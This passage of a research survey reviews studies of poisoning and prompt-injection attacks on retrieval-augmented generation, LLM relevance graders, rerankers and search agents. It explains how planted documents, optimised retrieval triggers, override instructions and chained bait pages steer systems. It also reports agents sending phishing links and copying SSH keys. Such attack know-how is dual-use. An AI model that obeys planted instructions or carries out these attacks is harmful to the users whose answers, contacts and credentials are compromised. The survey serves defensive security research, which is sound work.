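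GPT-4o was far more lenient about irrelevant text in relevant passages. Tamber and Lin inserted a random sentence from another document into passages that answered the question. GPT-4o still gave a perfect score of 3 to 53% of these passages when the sentence came at the start, and to 31% when it came at the end. Adding a second sentence at the start raised the rate slightly, to 56%. When GPT-4o had written the relevant passages, the rate was 93% for passages of about 50 words and 100% for those of about 200. Hateful sentences lowered the scores, but 41% of passages containing one still got a 3, compared with 63% of passages containing other sentences of similar length.

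Tamber and Lin count any score of 2 or above as a looser form of success, and report rates above 90% for GPT-4o. Under the judge's instructions, however, 2 is the correct score for an answer surrounded by extraneous material. A yes-or-no grader would also be right to accept such a passage, because it does answer the question. But the extraneous material could include an instruction to the generator, and a check for relevance alone provides no basis for rejecting the passage.

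The same study shows why this kind of passage is useful to an attacker. When BGE-large, an embedding model, ranked the passages, random words with the question inserted three times came first in the whole collection 39% of the time, but GPT-4o never gave them a perfect score. A relevant 100-word passage written by GPT-4o, with one random sentence added, ranked first 36% of the time and earned a perfect score 99% of the time. Tamber and Lin tested the retriever and judge separately, so these figures don't measure how often the same passage would both rank first and earn a perfect score.

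### Obeying an instruction or responding to content

A planted instruction can raise a passage's score even if the model doesn't follow it. *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2024) tests monoT5, an older reranker that reads one passage at a time and estimates the probability that the next word is "true", meaning relevant. With the base-size model and the 2019 TREC questions, adding the word "relevant" five times to the start of a passage raised it by an average of 64 places among 1,000 candidates. Labelling the passage relevant raised it by 31 places, but labelling it not relevant raised it by 47. If the model had been acting on the labels' meaning, the second label should have lowered the rank. Some meaningless control text also raised passages, by up to 111 places on the smallest model.

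Tests of instructions therefore need a comparison with similar text that gives no instruction. Qian and colleagues' attack, which replaces the grading task with finding a marker, does not need this comparison, because finding a marker is unrelated to relevance and the attack worked almost every time. Weaker effects are harder to interpret. Alaofi and colleagues' "instruction" is closer to a false claim, since it asserts that the passage contains the exact answer. It had less effect than the query words, and most of the larger models still gave random words a score of 0 when it was present.

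*The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (Vo, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested injected instructions and query phrases in eight languages. The researchers measured how often two open models rated passages as more relevant than human assessors had. Without an attack, this false-positive rate was 22% for GPT-OSS-20B and 26% for Qwen3-32B according to their table, but 19% and 23% according to their text.

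| Planted text | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 26% |
| Instruction in English | 69% | 54% |
| Instruction in Russian | 38% | 62% |
| Instruction in Arabic | 25% | 50% |
| Instruction in Swahili | 18% | 35% |
| Query phrase, all eight languages | 25–31% | 30–38% |

The effect of an instruction depended heavily on the language and the model. Query phrases had a small effect in every language, and for GPT-OSS-20B some of the increases were no larger than the difference between the two baselines. This pattern is consistent with models following instructions and responding to topical words through different mechanisms. The results also show that instructions can work on a judge that is given one passage at a time, though less reliably than in Qian and colleagues' comparisons.

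The two mechanisms need different defences. When Vo and colleagues had a model remove suspected injections before grading, the false-positive rates for English instructions fell to 25% and 30%. They report that the filter usually failed to recognise query phrases as an attack, but in their table the rates for query phrases are also close to the baseline. Irrelevant passages written to sound natural still produced rates of up to 35% on Qwen3-32B after filtering.

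Tamber and Lin told GPT-4o not to give the top score of 3 to passages with unrelated content. This cut the share of passages with random sentences that scored a 3 from about 42% to between 10% and 11%, averaged over their test conditions. About 90% still scored at least 2, and GPT-4o's scores moved further from those of human assessors.

### Tests of the graders in agentic RAG

No published experiment appears to have measured how planted text changes the verdict of a corrective RAG evaluator, Self-RAG's relevance marker or a prompted yes-or-no grader on its own. *PoisonedRAG* comes closest, with attacks on complete Self-RAG and corrective RAG systems in which 74% to 87% of target questions received the attacker's answer. Planted passages must often have passed the relevance checks, but the final answers don't show how often, or whether the checks removed any legitimate passages.

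Corrective RAG's evaluator is a version of T5, the model family behind Flan-T5 and monoT5, and is trained to output only a score. It might therefore ignore commands, as Flan-T5 mostly did, but respond to well-chosen words, as monoT5 did. Its reliance on matching names also suggests that word choice could affect its scores. Trimming documents may not help much. In Yalavarthi's reproduction, the system cuts documents into strips of three sentences, scores each strip and keeps up to five. A sentence planted between two relevant ones in the same strip would share their score and could reach the generator with them.

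These studies also do not show whether planted text can make LangChain's grader reject a whole block, because every attack described here was designed to promote a passage. A direct test would add planted text to a block that contains a good answer and count how often the verdict changed to "no".

### What an isolated test can show

In an isolated test, researchers change only the planted text, so they can show that it caused the change in verdict. They can also compare models, formats and placements fairly. The rates may not carry over to current systems, since the newest models in these experiments came out in 2025.

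A high success rate can also be a poor measure of the risk to a working pipeline, which depends on how often the retriever returns the passage and whether the grader would have accepted it without the instruction. Suppose a retriever returns an off-topic page for 1% of questions, and a planted instruction raises the grader's acceptance of it from 5% to 95%. The instruction increases the share of questions for which the page reaches the generator by only 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.9 percentage points, although the grader would look severely vulnerable in an isolated test. Now suppose the attacker writes an on-topic page, which the retriever returns for 60% of questions and the grader accepts 80% of the time without any instruction. The page already reaches the generator for 48% of questions, and an instruction that guaranteed acceptance would add 12 points.

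Injected instructions may matter more for a reranker, because an on-topic page has to compete with other good passages for a few places. Qian and colleagues' attacks are most relevant here, but their tests begin after the page has reached the reranker. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) investigates whether prompt injections survive in more realistic RAG settings.

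## Experiments on whole pipelines with a single search

*PoisonedRAG* is the usual baseline for testing whether a planted text can influence the answer in a system that searches once. Each planted text has two parts. One part gets the text retrieved and, in the black-box version, is a copy of the target question. The other supports the attacker's answer. With five planted texts per question, the attack worked about 90% of the time.

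That set-up favoured the attacker. The pipeline had no reranker, and the retriever returned five passages, so five planted texts could displace all the genuine ones. The same method is less effective with only one planted text per question. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports a 58% success rate for it on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, with Llama-2-7B as the generator. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents attacks designed to need only one text. They worked about as well when the system retrieved 30 passages as when it retrieved 5.

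### Seven attacks on a shopping assistant

Earlier studies of prompt injection in product recommendation reported success rates of around 80%, but they gave the edited document directly to the generator. *Can It Reach the Generator?* adds a retriever and a reranker.

The corpus consists of Amazon product listings, and the attacker adds text to one listing so that a shopping assistant will recommend the product. For each query, a retriever returns ten listings, a reranker orders them, and the top five go to the generator, which recommends three. The researchers ran 200 queries with BM25, a keyword retriever, and 200 with an embedding model. Qwen3-8B served as both the reranker and the generator. The attack text was added to a listing that the reranker had originally placed sixth or tenth. Because the generator receives only the top five, it could not have recommended that product without the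 attack.

The seven attacks fall into three groups:

- One adds a fixed override instruction, the version from Qian and colleagues that redefines relevance. It requires no access to the system.
- Three use a language model to write the added text and revise it in response to the target system's output. Two of these, CORE-review and CORE-reason, start from templates based on a product review and on reasoning. The third, TAP, explores a branching tree of candidate texts.
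- Three use a model's gradients to choose about 30 tokens, as in Xing and colleagues' attack on rankers.

The researchers recorded whether the retriever returned the edited listing in its top ten, whether the reranker kept it in its top five, and whether the generator recommended the product. These three outcomes correspond to the factors in the formula for end-to-end attack success rate.

In the frozen-context test, they placed the edited listing in a fixed position among the ten candidates and ran the reranker and generator. In the end-to-end test, they put the edited listing back in the corpus, rebuilt the index and ran the whole pipeline. The table shows the results for products that started in tenth place, averaged over the two retrievers.

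| Attack | Recommended, frozen context | Retrieved, end-to-end | Kept, end-to-end | Recommended, end-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override instruction | 44% | 59% | 21% | 15% |
| CORE-review | 55% | 92% | 61% | 47% |
| CORE-reason | 50% | 95% | 68% | 54% |
| TAP | 57% | 88% | 43% | 40% |
| Three gradient-based attacks | 1–2% | 71–77% | 2–5% | 1–2% |

### Why the override instruction lost most

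The override instruction has nothing to do with the product, so adding it to a listing weakens the match with the shopper's query. The retriever failed to return the edited listing 41% of the time. That loss alone would have cut the success rate only from 44% to about 26%. The rest of the fall came later in the pipeline:

$$0.59 \times 0.35 \times 0.72 \approx 0.15$$

The second factor is the share of retrieved listings that the reranker kept. In the frozen-context test, the reranker kept 69%.

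The listing's position may explain part of this difference. The frozen-context test put the listing tenth, last in the reranker's input. In a separate test with the same products, the override instruction got the listing into the reranker's top three 66% of the time from tenth place but only 31% from sixth. The frozen-context test may therefore have overstated the attack's success, both by skipping retrieval and by giving the instruction its best position. The generator, by contrast, was more likely to recommend a product whose listing came earlier.

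The model-written attacks lost less of their effectiveness because their text stayed close to the query. CORE-reason even did slightly better end-to-end than in the frozen-context test. Its template leads the model to repeat the shopper's query several times, and the retriever scores such text higher.

The gradient-based attacks had already failed in the frozen-context test, so retrieval was not their main problem. The researchers attribute the failure to optimising the text for the generator rather than the reranker that processes it first.

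### How the reranker helped the attacker

The researchers compared frozen-context tests with and without the reranker to isolate its effect. When the generator received all ten listings, reranking raised the success rate of the override and model-written attacks by an average of 25.5 percentage points because it moved the edited listing up the order. Keeping only the top five listings then lowered the success rate by an average of 4.6 points across all seven attacks. TAP's success rate fell by 17 points at this step because its listings often ranked between sixth and tenth.

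Most of the difficulty was in getting a listing into the top five. An assistant that picked three of its five listings at random would recommend each one 60% of the time. For the override and model-written attacks, the generator recommended 72% to 94% of the edited listings it received, so the added text had less effect at this step than the raw rates suggest.

The starting position also mattered. For products that began in sixth place, the average success rate over all seven attacks was 33% in both tests. CORE-reason's success rate rose from 56% in the frozen-context test to 70% end-to-end, while the override instruction's fell from 45% to 29%. The paper's conclusion that frozen-context tests greatly overstate the threat therefore holds only for some attacks and starting positions.

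The experiment covers one model, Qwen3-8B, and one kind of search. The researchers also optimised the white-box attacks against Qwen3-8B, which should have helped the attacker. Other features of the set-up could have either helped or hindered the attacker. The pipeline did not rewrite queries, and it judged products on their text alone, whereas a real shop could also use ratings and sales records, which are harder to fake.

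### Text designed to be retrieved

Chang and colleagues start from the retriever. They divide a planted document into a trigger, a short string of tokens whose only job is to get the document retrieved, and the attack text $D$. For a target query $q$ and an embedding model $E$, they look for the trigger $x$ that maximises

$$f(x) = \mathrm{sim}\big(E(q),\, E(x \parallel D)\big)$$

where $\parallel$ joins the two texts and sim is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. The search begins with random strings. It scores each one, keeps the best fifth, makes their tokens more likely in the next batch, and repeats. The attacker needs to know the query and have access to the embedding model, but doesn't need its weights or the contents of the corpus. With OpenAI's embedding model, each trigger cost about $0.21.

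The researchers tested 100 queries on each of 11 collections, the largest of which contained 8.8 million documents. They planted one document per query and checked whether it appeared in the top five results. It never did without a trigger, but adding one of five to ten tokens almost always put it there on seven of the collections. MS MARCO, a large set of web passages, and ArguAna, a collection of arguments, were harder. Triggers of around 15 tokens typically succeeded more than 80% of the time on these two, so the paper's claim of "near-100% retrieval" slightly overstates the results. Copying the query in place of a trigger, as *PoisonedRAG* does, worked only about 20% of the time on ArguAna.

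The size of the collection made no visible difference to the attack's success, which depended instead on how closely the honest documents matched the query. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best honest passage's similarity to the query averaged 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. Questions that the collection answers poorly are therefore easier to attack.

A trigger made for one embedding model may not work on another. Triggers made for a small Qwen model reached the top five results on OpenAI's model only 10% of the time, although those made for OpenAI's model did so 74% of the time on average across all eight models tested. Rewording the query hindered the attack less than changing the embedding model did, usually lowering the retrieval rate by under 10%.

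### Why the two studies seem to disagree

An override instruction reached the top ten 59% of the time in the shopping experiment, where the attacker added it to a product listing that was already on topic. But in Chang and colleagues' tests, instructions never reached the top five without a trigger, because the attacker planted each one alone in a new document, with no text to match the query.

The high retrieval rates also come from a pipeline that is easier to attack. Chang and colleagues used embeddings alone, with no reranker or keyword search, and acknowledge that either might weaken the attack. A trigger only has to produce the right embedding and need not make sense as language, so a reranker that reads the query and document together might reject it. However, a language model used as a reranker might instead obey the instruction that follows the trigger.

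Both studies found that text unrelated to the query is hard to retrieve, and that an attacker can overcome this by matching the text to the query. They make different assumptions about how much attackers know, but the strongest attacks in both assume the attacker knows the query. This is realistic for common questions but less so for unusual ones.

### From retrieval to a changed answer

Even in Chang and colleagues' simpler pipeline, attacks could fail after the planted document was retrieved. In one experiment, the document contained an instruction to answer "Yes" to every question. The success rate averaged about 65% and ranged from 10% to 100% across combinations of model and collection. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document, the retriever almost always returned the planted document, yet the average success rate was 53%. The researchers' conclusion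 that nearly any model can be "reliably hijacked" after retrieval is stronger than these results support.

Their best-known result comes from testing an email assistant on a real employee's messages from the Enron email archive. They wrote ten questions about common topics in the inbox and planted one email for each. The assistant often reworded the question before searching, but planted emails with a trigger still nearly always reached the top five results. When one type of planted email contained a copy of the user's question instead of a trigger, it reached the top five only 56% of the time.

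With GPT-4o, the results varied greatly with the attacker's goal. The most effective version, which combined a trigger with the user's question, made a single agent send a phishing link to all the user's contacts in 98% of runs. It changed the answer to the attacker's choice in 16% and got the agent to run a malicious script in 2%. In a system of several cooperating agents, the script ran in 80% of cases and copied the user's SSH keys, credentials for logging in to other computers. The abstract gives this figure as "over 80%", but the results table gives exactly 80%, with a standard deviation of 7 points.

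Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent that runs code trusts a request from another agent because it never sees the original email. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also changed the wording of the attack for the multi-agent system, so the extra agents may not account for the whole jump from 2% to 80%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the rates may differ for newer models.

The same experiment shows that a frozen-context test can understate an attack. When the researchers placed the malicious text directly in the multi-agent system's context, it succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 80% for the version that had to be retrieved. Adding the user's question to the email made it easier to retrieve and may also have made the agents more likely to act on it.

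### Chunking and reranking

Splitting documents into passages, or chunks, before indexing can separate the part of a planted text that gets it retrieved from the part that carries the false answer. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) reran *PoisonedRAG* and two later attacks, The RAG Paradox and Joint-GCG, with and without chunking and reranking. They also designed an attack, CRCP, to work despite both. The table gives the range of success rates across six generators and three sets of questions.

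| Attack | Retriever only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| *PoisonedRAG*, black-box version | 84–93% | 12–17% |
| The RAG Paradox | 85–94% | 14–24% |
| Joint-GCG | 88–96% | 27–37% |
| CRCP | 90–96% | 89–96% |

Nie and colleagues measured the damage from chunking by dividing the query's similarity to the best chunk of a planted document by its similarity to the whole document. A ratio of 1 means that splitting the document does not weaken the attack. With chunks of 128 characters, the median ratio was 0.32 for *PoisonedRAG* and 0.81 for CRCP.

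CRCP writes passages that each make sense and answer the question on their own. It then adjusts the wording to score well with both a retriever and a reranker, and shifts the chunk boundaries so that the text still works when it is split differently. The attacker doesn't need the target system's weights, but the main version uses open models of the same type. The attack's success rate with GPT-4o was 92%. It fell to 56% when the researchers left out only the reranker's score, and to 14% when they optimised the text for retrieval alone.

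The main comparison adds chunking and reranking together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the older attacks' failure. The chunks were also small. Even the largest, at 512 characters, was about half the maximum in LangChain's tutorial, and a chunk of 128 characters holds only around 20 words. Some of the reported successes were probably answers that mentioned both the attacker's answer and the correct one. With *PoisonedRAG* and GPT-4o on Natural Questions, 88% of answers matched the attacker's answer and 33% contained the correct one, so at least 21% counted as both if the two figures cover the same questions.

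Two other studies support the finding that reranking weakens attacks but does not stop those designed with it in mind. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) tests planted text designed to preserve a passage's meaning. A small reranker reduced the share of questions with a planted passage in the top ten from 84.6% to 73.2%, and larger rerankers reduced it to about 68%. Combining reranking with hybrid retrieval, which typically uses both keywords and embeddings, reduced it to 67.3%, and the attack then succeeded 41.5% of the time.

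*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, presented at ICML in 2026, found that reranking made earlier attacks much less effective. The paper's own attack makes small, readable edits to convincing but misleading documents so that they pass the reranker. It outperformed the earlier attacks and could remain dangerous with only one planted document.

### Answers that are useless instead of false

An attacker can also do harm by preventing a useful answer. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals* by Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), a single planted document leads the generator to discuss a question fluently without answering it, for instance by suggesting that the sources conflict. The researchers call this a soft failure. It can be harder to notice than a refusal because users may attribute a vague answer to gaps in the documents.

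The planted document starts with the question, continues with a passage on the same topic and ends with text that casts doubt on any definite answer. A language model repeatedly rewrites this ending. Another model scores how useful the resulting answers are, and this process keeps the versions whose answers come closest to the intended level of vagueness.

The experiments used questions that the system had answered properly before the attack. The planted document reached the top five results for 94% to 100% of them. In the main experiments, it caused a soft failure 80% to 98% of the time, depending on the questions and the generator, and an outright refusal at most 14% of the time. A version of *PoisonedRAG* adapted to the same goal succeeded 27% to 84% of the time. The attack still worked without copying the question, though its success rate fell from 81% to 74% in a test on HotpotQA.

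The attack remained effective when the system retrieved more passages. On Natural Questions, its success rate with Mistral-7B rose from 86% to 92% as retrieved passages increased from four to ten, and the rates for two Llama 2 models stayed above 93%.

These experiments used embedding-based retrieval without a reranker, and the main generators date from 2023. The same usefulness score guided the attack and measured its success, which could inflate the results. The researchers did check the score against human ratings and other models.

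### How much each pipeline choice matters

Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, tested 432 pipelines, covering every combination of their chosen datasets, retrievers, retrieval depths, databases, chunk settings and generators. They used 100 pairs of similar questions from HotpotQA and MS MARCO. Each planted passage opened with a sentence that contained the question and a wrong answer. They then used a linear regression to estimate the average effect of each choice on the attack success rate. The table lists the five largest effects.

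| Change to the pipeline | Change in attack success rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Use gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout as the generator | +17 |
| Use a graph-based retriever instead of BM25 | −14 |
| Use an embedding retriever instead of BM25 | −7 |
| Poison two databases instead of one | +6 |
| Search two databases instead of one | −4 |

The choice of generator had the largest effect. gpt-oss-120b abstained less often than Llama 4 Scout and followed the planted claims more often. The same retriever can therefore look safe with one generator and less safe with another.

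The second database was a copy of the first, so adding a clean one gave the unpoisoned passages more chances to compete with the poisoned ones. Poisoning the copy too roughly cancelled this effect, leaving the attack's success rate about 2 points higher than with a single poisoned database, so extra sources help only if the attacker can't write to them.

Retrieving five passages instead of two raised the chance of including a planted one by 9 percentage points, but its average effect on the success rate was too small to be included in the table. The effect of retrieval depth also varied with the dataset and the retriever. On HotpotQA, the results at greater depths almost always included the planted passage with every retriever. The graph-based retriever, which follows links between documents, gave its clearest protection on MS MARCO.

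The advantage of embeddings over BM25 is probably due in part to the attack used. Keyword retrievers favour passages that repeat the question, whereas Chang and colleagues' triggers are designed to exploit embeddings. In the shopping experiment, the choice of retriever made little difference to most attacks, but CORE-reason got into the generator's input about 20 percentage points more often with embeddings than with BM25. Switching retriever types is therefore not a dependable defence.

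Pereira and colleagues found that changing the chunk size from 512 to 768 tokens made almost no difference. This is consistent with the results of Nie and colleagues, who measured chunks in characters. A token is about four characters of English, so even the 512-token chunks were roughly four times as long as Nie and colleagues' largest. A short planted passage would usually fit inside a chunk of that size.

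Pereira and colleagues did not test reranking, which had some of the largest effects in the other experiments. Reranking and chunking together cut *PoisonedRAG*'s success rate by roughly 70 to 80 points. In *SilentRetrieval*, reranking alone lowered the attack's success rate by about 11 points. In the shopping experiment, it raised the success rate of the override and model-written attacks by about 25 points before the cut to five listings. The type of reranker may explain some of this difference. The shopping assistant reranked with a general language model that can follow instructions in a listing, while the other two studies used smaller models trained to score relevance.

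## Experiments on agents that rewrite queries and search repeatedly

Experiments have found that repeated searching can protect an agent from planted text or expose it further. It protects fairly well against planted instructions to give an answer unrelated to the question, but less well against a plausible false answer or a series of documents that each lead the agent to the next.

### An attack that spans several searches

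*KidnapRAG*, published in July 2026, considers an attacker who can publish documents but cannot see the agent's model, prompts or retriever. The attacker plants three types of document:

- Bait documents match the agent's early searches. Each claims that part of the user's question is invalid and directs the agent to search for an invented name.
- Chain-link documents come up in the search for that name. Each gives the agent a reason to continue and supplies the next query. An attack can use several in a row.
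- The final documents contain the attacker's answer and tell the agent to give it and stop.

To prepare, the attacker asks the agent the target question and notes the search queries it displays. A language model then writes five bait documents for each query, each opening with the query so that the retriever will rank it highly. Only the attacker's pages mention the invented name, so the attacker can reuse the later documents for any question without tailoring them.

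One of the test questions asks whether two plants are both orchids. Two older attacks put a command or a false claim in the first search results, but the agent returned to the question and searched for the second plant. In the new attack, the bait documents claimed that the first plant's name was not a valid genus. The agent searched for a quotation by an invented person, followed that lead through several more searches and gave the attacker's response without returning to the question about orchids.

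### Results on two agents and four models

The researchers tested ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and searching, and WebThinker, a research agent for models that reason at length before answering. Each agent ran with two open-weight models on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and two similar sets, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA. An attack succeeded if the final output contained the attacker's response, which was the same harmful phrase for every question.

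The researchers also ran seven older attacks, including *PoisonedRAG*, with the same number of documents per query and the same method of getting them retrieved. Each table cell gives the new attack's success rate, followed by that of the best older attack in the same setting.

| Agent and model | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | 39% / 35% | 66% / 61% | 54% / 53% |
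| ReAct, Llama-3.3-70B | 64% / 16% | 78% / 21% | 62% / 18% |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | 51% / 4% | 57% / 18% | 46% / 8% |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 23% / 9% | 53% / 7% | 39% / 10% |

The new attack clearly outperformed older attacks with three of the four models. With Qwen2.5, an older attack called Fake Completion did almost as well, and the gaps of 1 to 5 points are too small to be reliable with 100 questions. The paper reports Fake Completion's results only in the appendix, not in the main results table. When the researchers changed the attacker's response to a database command, another older attack outperformed the new one with Qwen2.5 on HotpotQA, by 42% to 39%.

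The table also slightly favors the new attack, because the researchers tested it with zero to four chain-link stages and the table reports the best result for each setting. Adding stages usually raised the success rate, but not always. On HotpotQA, the rate ranged from 3% to 23% with DeepSeek-R1 and from 46% to 64% with Llama, depending on the number of stages.

All four models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are far behind current frontier models, so the rates may not carry over.

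### Why the sequence mattered

The researchers removed each type of document in turn and also tried merging the text of all three types into one document. The table shows the results on HotpotQA.

| Version of the attack | ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | WebThinker, QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 39% | 51% |
| Without bait documents | 21% | 9% |
| Without chain-link documents | 28% | 19% |
| All three merged into one | 12% | 6% |
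| Without final documents | 0% | 0% |

Merging the documents cut WebThinker's rate from 51% to 6%, although the agent could still read the same content. The order and timing of the text therefore mattered as well as its content, probably because each stage contains only a request for another search, which is normal for an agent. By the time the agent reads the command to give the attacker's answer, its recent searches have all been about the invented name.

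Without the final documents, the agent has no planted answer to give, but the diversion can still stop it from answering correctly. An attacker who only wants to make an agent useless may therefore not need a false answer. ReAct with Llama answered 75% of HotpotQA questions correctly without an attack and 18% after a diversion with no planted answer. WebThinker with QwQ was less affected, and its accuracy fell from 71% to 61%.

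The researchers also measured how far an agent's reasoning moved towards the attacker's answer. They converted the first and last reasoning steps, the attacker's answer and the correct answer into embeddings $z_1$, $z_m$, $y_t$ and $y_c$, and calculated

$$S = \big[\cos(z_m, y_t) - \cos(z_1, y_t)\big] - \big[\cos(z_m, y_c) - \cos(z_1, y_c)\big]$$

A positive score means the reasoning moved closer to the attacker's answer than to the correct one. The score averaged 0.31 for successful attacks and about zero for failed ones. Some of this difference comes from the measure itself, because an agent that is about to give the attacker's answer will usually mention it in its last step. The merged-document test is better evidence that the sequence itself was responsible.

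### What the attacker needs

Some agents hide their search queries. The researchers repeated the test on WebThinker with an attacker who could not see any intermediate steps. The attack succeeded 23% to 38% of the time, compared with 23% to 57% when the steps were visible. With QwQ on MuSiQue, the rate fell from 57% to 30%, but with DeepSeek-R1 on HotpotQA it stayed at 23%. Hiding the queries would therefore reduce the risk without removing it. The attacker still knew which question the user would ask.

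Query rewriting doesn't reliably keep planted documents out of search results either. Luo and colleagues cite InceptionRAG, an attack in which agents rewrote their queries and still reliably retrieved the planted documents.

The test assumed that the search system would index the attacker's documents, and its setup made it easy for them to appear in the results. The attacker wrote five bait documents for each observed query, and WebThinker retrieved five documents at a time, so planted text could fill the entire list. A single embedding model retrieved documents from collections of about 48,000 to 5.2 million. A public search engine would also rank pages by site reputation and might filter out new or suspicious ones.

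### Plausible false answers

Repeated searching may be a weaker defence than the failure of the older attacks suggests. *PoisonedRAG* produced the attacker's phrase at most 10% of the time on these agents, compared with about 90% in its original single-search tests, but two other studies found that agents remain vulnerable to fairly simple planted text.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks on a range of RAG designs. Their conditional systems adapt retrieval to the question, and their loop systems retrieve and generate repeatedly to refine an answer. Both remained susceptible, and documents written for plain RAG worked on several of the more advanced designs. The attacks succeeded much less often in systems that adapted their retrieval, which the researchers attribute to questions that don't reliably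 trigger a search. They were also less effective in multi-turn conversations. The researchers found that agents using RAG remained vulnerable and that the agents' extra complexity did not hinder the attacks.

Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* tested gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B as search agents on 641 questions from BrowseComp. Each question describes its answer through several obscure clues, so finding it can take many searches. For each question, a language model wrote an authoritative-sounding document supporting a wrong answer that another model had given earlier.

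When the researchers inserted this document directly into the results of one search, the agents gave the attacker's answer about 80% of the time. It made little difference whether the document appeared in the first search or the fifth. The agents then searched less and reported more confidence in their answers. According to Salesforce, they switched from looking for an answer to verifying the one in the document, and often kept it even when they found nothing to support it.

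In a more realistic version, the agents had to find the attacker's document among more than 100,000 others with a keyword retriever. The larger model gave the attacker's answer to 22.9% of questions, and its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%. If the document still produced the attacker's answer about 80% of the time once retrieved, the agent retrieved it for roughly 0.229 / 0.8 ≈ 29% of questions. On that assumption, most of the protection came from the difficulty of finding the document rather than from the agent checking it afterwards.

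An attacker might not know the exact question, so the researchers also broke each question into three facts and planted a document for each fact. This less targeted attack succeeded 18.5% of the time with the larger model.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

The choice of target answer probably explains much of the difference. In *KidnapRAG*, the attacker wanted the agent to output a harmful phrase that could not sensibly answer any of the questions, so an agent that returned to the user's question had good reason to ignore it. The attacker in the Salesforce test wanted a plausible wrong answer. Returning to the question would only have made the planted document look more useful, because it appeared to satisfy the clues.

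The accuracy figures in *KidnapRAG* support this explanation. With QwQ on 2WikiMultihopQA, the *PoisonedRAG* attack produced the attacker's phrase for only 2% of questions, but correct answers fell from 57% to 34%, so the agent had rejected the phrase without fully recovering from the attack. Testing both types of target on the same agent would show how much the choice of target matters.

Attacks also succeeded less often when the document collection held more correct evidence. Zhang and colleagues added passages containing the right answers to their collections. On HotpotQA, the success rate of black-box *PoisonedRAG* fell from 81% to 20% with a medium expansion and to 5% with a large one. The added passages gave less protection against CorruptRAG-AK, an attack that makes each planted text effective on its own. It still succeeded on 44% of questions in the large expansion of MS MARCO.

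Repeated searching could provide similar protection if each search brought in more correct passages, but on BrowseComp it often doesn't. The larger Salesforce agent answered only about a fifth of the questions correctly without an attack, so it would often have had no correct answer to compare with the planted one. It also stopped searching earlier once it had read the planted document, which left it fewer chances to find better information.

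### One search round compared with three

Luo and colleagues test this more directly by limiting the same agent to one search round or allowing three. Their attack, agenda seeding, is meant to get a product recommended without claiming that it is the best. One planted page is a buying guide that agrees with mainstream reviews but adds that reviewers have overlooked a certain measure of quality, which the attacker made up. Two other pages discuss the measure and report that the attacker's product leads on it. None of the pages contains an instruction to an AI system.

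The test covered 20 product categories with made-up brands, so the models could not rely on training data about those brands. In each category, one product was clearly the best and the attacker's product was third. The researchers used three recent models, Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3. Without an attack, all three chose the best product every time.

With three search rounds, agenda seeding put the attacker's product first in 16% of reports, and in 28% when the collection had fewer ordinary pages about the product category. Three pages that openly promoted the product succeeded 0% and 6% of the time in these two conditions, respectively. Adding a sentence that told AI assistants to recommend the product gave rates of 5% and 1%. These agents were thus good at resisting sales talk and commands, but less good at judging whether a new criterion was trustworthy.

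With Qwen and DeepSeek, the one-round version succeeded in 5 of 80 runs (6.2%), compared with 10 of 80 (12.5%) for the three-round version. This difference is too small to be conclusive. The share of reports that mentioned the invented measure rose more clearly, from 65% with one round to 95% with three.

Extra rounds let the agent look up the measure, which it did in 72% of runs on the fuller collection across all three models. But the attack didn't always depend on this, because the first search had already retrieved the pages about the measure in 40% of runs on that collection and 82% of runs on the sparser one.

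The models also differed in how they used what they found. DeepSeek mentioned the invented measure in every report but put the attacker's product first in only 2.5% of runs on the fuller collection, compared with 22.5% for Qwen and 30% for Kimi. An agent can follow a planted lead and still answer correctly if it doesn't give the new evidence too much weight.

### Steering a research plan

Deep-research agents often divide a question into subtasks and run a separate search for each. *FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted documents could change these subtasks and so spread a false account through a long report. In one example, the false account is that mainstream magnetic fusion has failed and that sonofusion, a proposed form of fusion driven by sound waves, is becoming dominant.

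The attacker writes up to five documents and in each one argues from an uncontroversial premise to a conclusion. Later documents build on the conclusions of earlier ones, so the set looks like several sources that agree. If the agent reads some of them while planning, it may create a subtask about sonofusion. Searches for that subtask then retrieve more of the attacker's documents, which shape one part of the report and can influence the next round of questions.

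The main tests used an open-source agent, GPT Researcher, with OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. The researchers chose 25 questions and wrote five documents for each. In the web version, the planted documents competed with real search results for a fixed number of places.

A long report can be partly wrong, so a simple success rate would miss much of the damage. Pan and colleagues instead define PRISM, a weighted share of the report's claims that match the planted documents. A language model extracts 30 claims from the report, sorts them into five types and checks each for a match. Factual claims have a weight of 4, recommendations 5, comparative judgements 6, causal explanations 7 and claims that frame the whole topic 8. If $C$ is the set of extracted claims and $w(c)$ is the weight of claim $c$, then

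$$\mathrm{PRISM} = \frac{\sum_{c \in C} m(c)\,w(c)}{\sum_{c \in C} w(c)}$$

where $m(c)$ is 1 if the claim matches a planted document and 0 if it doesn't. For a tiny report with two factual claims and one framing claim, of which only the framing claim matches, the score would be 8 / (4 + 4 + 8) = 50%.

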